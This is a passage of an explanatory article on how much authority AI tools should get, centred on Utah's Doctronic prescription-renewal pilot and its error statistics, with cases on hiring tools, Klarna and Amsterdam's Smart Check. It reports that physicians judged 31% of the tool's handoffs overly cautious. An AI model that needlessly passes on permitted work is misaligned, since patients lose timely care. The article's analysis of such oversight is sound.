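Naming a physician as the prescriber adds less accountability than it seems to. Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against a physician whose only part in a renewal was being the named prescriber. This keeps her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also means that the state won't discipline the one person named on the prescription. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's own accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The State of Utah's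 *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides, lists later changes to the terms that were meant to clarify liability. It still seems unsettled how a court would divide the blame between the company and the physician.

### What Utah has reported so far

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

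In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the worry about single mistakes, but the board also warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported. Four renewals in a row can each look reasonable and still leave a patient on the wrong drug for a year. The agreement addresses this by limiting the number of renewals before a patient has to see a clinician. The FDA has so far left the matter to Utah and has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to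 refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In May, Utah published results for the first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. The tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of these handoffs overly cautious. The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered the results.

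The higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician apparently reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information. That review could only raise the approval rate, so 91% is the safer figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

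### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose that physicians had found nothing wrong with 250 renewals in a row. If the tool's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Unless n is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

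| Cases without an error | The error rate could still be | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Finding no errors in 250 cases is good evidence that the tool is wrong less than one time in 20, but it isn't enough to show that the tool is wrong less than one time in 100.

Even the 1.2% bound is optimistic, because it holds only if reviewers notice every error and the cases are independent. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.6 × 250), or 2%. The cases may not be independent, because the amended rule counts prescriptions, and Doctronic says many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, and the tool's errors came from misunderstanding a patient's history, the evidence would be closer to 100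 independent cases than to 250.

Rare, severe errors are even harder to detect. Suppose one renewal in 5,000 puts somebody in hospital. The chance of seeing at least one such case is about 5% in the first 250 renewals and 22% in the first 1,250. The tool would probably pass both phases, then cause about 20 hospital admissions in every 100,000 renewals. Even when a case does occur, a physician who reviews the file that day may not learn about the harm, since it could appear weeks later.

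The cases a tool decides can also change after the test. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the tool to approve more requests, given how many of its handoffs were overly cautious. If the tool approved all the requests it had been overly cautious about, its approvals would rise from 72 to about 81 in every 100 requests, and one approval in nine would be of a kind it had never made under supervision. The state's office has said it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution, which seems wise.

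Real reviews are also noisier than a clean run. According to the state's slides, physicians agree with the tool as often as they agree with one another. A tool could hardly do better on this measure. But if two competent physicians differ on several cases in every hundred, agreement rates can't reveal a 1% error rate. To detect errors that rare, the state would have to track what happened to the patients.

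### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah expanded what AI tools may do in healthcare. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new pilots, for refills, pelvic-floor exercise plans and acne. In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's tool scans a patient's face, grades the acne and chooses a treatment, so it writes first prescriptions as well as renewals.

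In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Even if the first 100 contain no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, so Utah is asking for less evidence for a bigger step. The low risk of harm can justify this, because the pilot covers only eight creams and gels whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The reviews are also likely to be more independent, since the licensing board chose the physician who oversees them. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still doubts that any AI can meet the standards needed to practise medicine alone.

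### How a hiring tool gains authority

Mello also warned about "scope creep", in which a supplier may be able to change a tool substantially after a customer has adopted it, with much less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. Customers also expand a tool's role themselves. Chief Talent Officer, the source of the example of the 600 applicants, describes how a screening tool could come to remove 450 of them.

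A hiring tool might at first summarise CVs and then start ranking them. The recruiters have too many to read, so somebody sets a cutoff and they see only the top quarter. Later somebody connects the cutoff to the email system, and everyone below it gets a rejection. Each step saves time and looks like a settings change, so the tool ends up rejecting applicants without anyone having approved it to do that.

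The article calls this drift common and cites a 2022 survey in which 64% of HR professionals said their tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants. That shows how many employers have reached the last stages, but some may have chosen automatic filtering deliberately rather than drifted into it. In the same survey, 19% of organisations using such tools said they had overlooked or excluded qualified people.

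An employer could find out what happened from records that most software can keep:

| Change | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| From summaries to ranking | The supplier's release notes, and the date on which somebody switched ranking on |
| From ranking to a cutoff | A settings log with the old value, the new value and the name of the person who changed it |
| From a cutoff to rejections | The times of rejection emails, compared with the times at which anyone opened the applications |

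The most useful measure is the share of rejected applicants whose application nobody opened. It should be near zero while the tool only summarises applications, and it would jump when a cutoff was introduced. It would also rise if recruiters stopped scrolling down the ranked list, a change that would not appear in any settings log.

The employer should also keep the applications below the cutoff. If a recruiter reads 50 of the 450 at random and finds nobody worth interviewing, there could still be about 25 suitable people among the 450, by much the same reasoning as the rule of three. Missing that many may be acceptable, but someone should make that decision knowingly.

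Courts may want these records too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge allowed discrimination claims against a supplier of screening software to proceed, partly because employers may have delegated the task of rejecting applicants to the supplier. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday is liable. A supplier can also move the boundary for thousands of customers at once by changing a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

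### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers now finished in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

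Klarna kept the assistant but let customers reach a person if they wanted one, a change that headlines treated as a reversal. Late in 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

Little independent evidence supports the reason Klarna gave. The company published figures on speed and savings, but apparently no comparison of how well the assistant and human staff solved the same kinds of problem. A two-minute chat may mean the customer got her refund or gave up. Klarna reported fewer repeat enquiries in 2024, which suggests that most customers hadn't given up, so it is unclear where the lower quality appeared.

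### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a tool that flagged welfare applications for investigation, after trying it on live applications in 2023. An early version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, and the developers had used past cases to correct for this. In the live trial, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The city gave these results as its reasons for stopping.

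Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw examined the project and published a similar account in 2025. Their account isn't fully independent because they relied heavily on the city's data, but they had no stake in the tool. The failure is also an example of a changed case mix, because a correction that had worked on old applications didn't work on new ones.

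Amsterdam could stop fairly easily because caseworkers were still doing the job, whereas Klarna had to recruit. An organisation that wants to be able to return work from AI to people has to keep enough staff who know the work, or at least find out how long it would take to recruit them.

### When to review the boundary

The luggage insurer shouldn't wait for a scandal before it looks at its boundary again. It can decide in advance which events will prompt a review:

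| Trigger | What may have changed | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Which claims the tool gets wrong | Run both versions on the same settled claims and have a handler read those on which they differ |
| New data or tools | How much damage an error can do | Test the tool again with the new access before switching it on |
| New users | The mix of claims | Measure the error rate for the new customers separately |
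| A rising override rate | The tool, the claims or the handlers | Check a sample of the overruled claims against the original documents |
| An incident | The worst mistake the insurer thought possible | Give that kind of claim back to handlers until somebody finds the cause |

The Business Times columnist makes a good case for the second row, arguing that approval to draft a reply should not become permission to issue a refund. New data can also make a tool safer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to consult patients' existing health records, and the state's slides list improved requirements on this among the changes to the pilot. But even a helpful change makes the earlier test results less relevant.

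Reviewers need a threshold for the override rate, or they will investigate random variation. If handlers normally overrule 50 of 500 recommendations a day, chance alone will usually put the number between 37 and 63, so a day with 55 is normal. If the number stays around 80 every day for a week, something has changed. A falling rate is also worth investigating, because handlers may have stopped checking the recommendations.

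Slow changes may never set off any of these triggers, so an expiry date helps. Under Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic, the permission lapses unless someone decides to extend it. At most companies, a tool keeps its authority until somebody finds time to object. The columnist also recommends practising how to stop the system, which would show the insurer whether its handlers could cope with a week of claims without the tool.

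### Whether better models should earn more authority

Some people would let a tool's authority grow automatically with its performance. If the insurer has agreed that the tool may pay any kind of claim on which its error rate is below 6%, and a new version cuts the rate on camera claims from 8% to 4%, a committee meeting would only cause delay. Each camera claim would cost 16 euros with the tool and 24 with a handler, and travellers would get their money sooner. In medicine, delay can also do harm. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of patients' failure to take their medicines to difficulty getting prescriptions. That is a company's estimate, but unnecessary review must harm some patients. A rule fixed in advance also keeps a manager's enthusiasm or nerves from influencing the decision.

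The article in Chief Talent Officer disagrees, arguing that neither a better AI system nor a workforce that has become better at using it should automatically get more authority. Accurately predicting who is likely to resign doesn't settle who should get a pay rise. People also tend to give a familiar tool more autonomy, as experienced Claude Code users do, and can easily mistake familiarity for evidence that the tool is reliable. Claims that a system is better are often based on a supplier's tests on other work. A new version that is better on average may be worse on hospital bills, and it hasn't been through the 250 supervised cases that its predecessor passed.

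The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A lower error rate on the insurer's own camera claims is a good reason to let the tool pay more of them, and the insurer could safely make that change automatic. The release of a stronger model is only a reason to rerun the test. Where a decision is left to a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as in a criminal trial, a test result alone should not move the boundary.

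Utah's office says that its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a tool that misses a benchmark stays in its current phase. A tool that meets its benchmarks still needs the office's approval to advance. This arrangement is sensible for prescriptions, but the agreement with Doctronic sets no pass mark for the measures it lists, such as how often physicians agree with the tool. The office could therefore approve phase two at 91% agreement or refuse it at 97%, and no outsider could show that it had broken its own rule.

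Automatic changes are easier to defend when they reduce a tool's authority. If the error rate on camera claims rises above 6%, the insurer's software could send those claims back to handlers the same day, which would take up some of their time. But a patient in a rural county with no physician could miss her blood-pressure pills if she lost the tool overnight, so Utah would need to arrange who takes over before it made such a change automatic.
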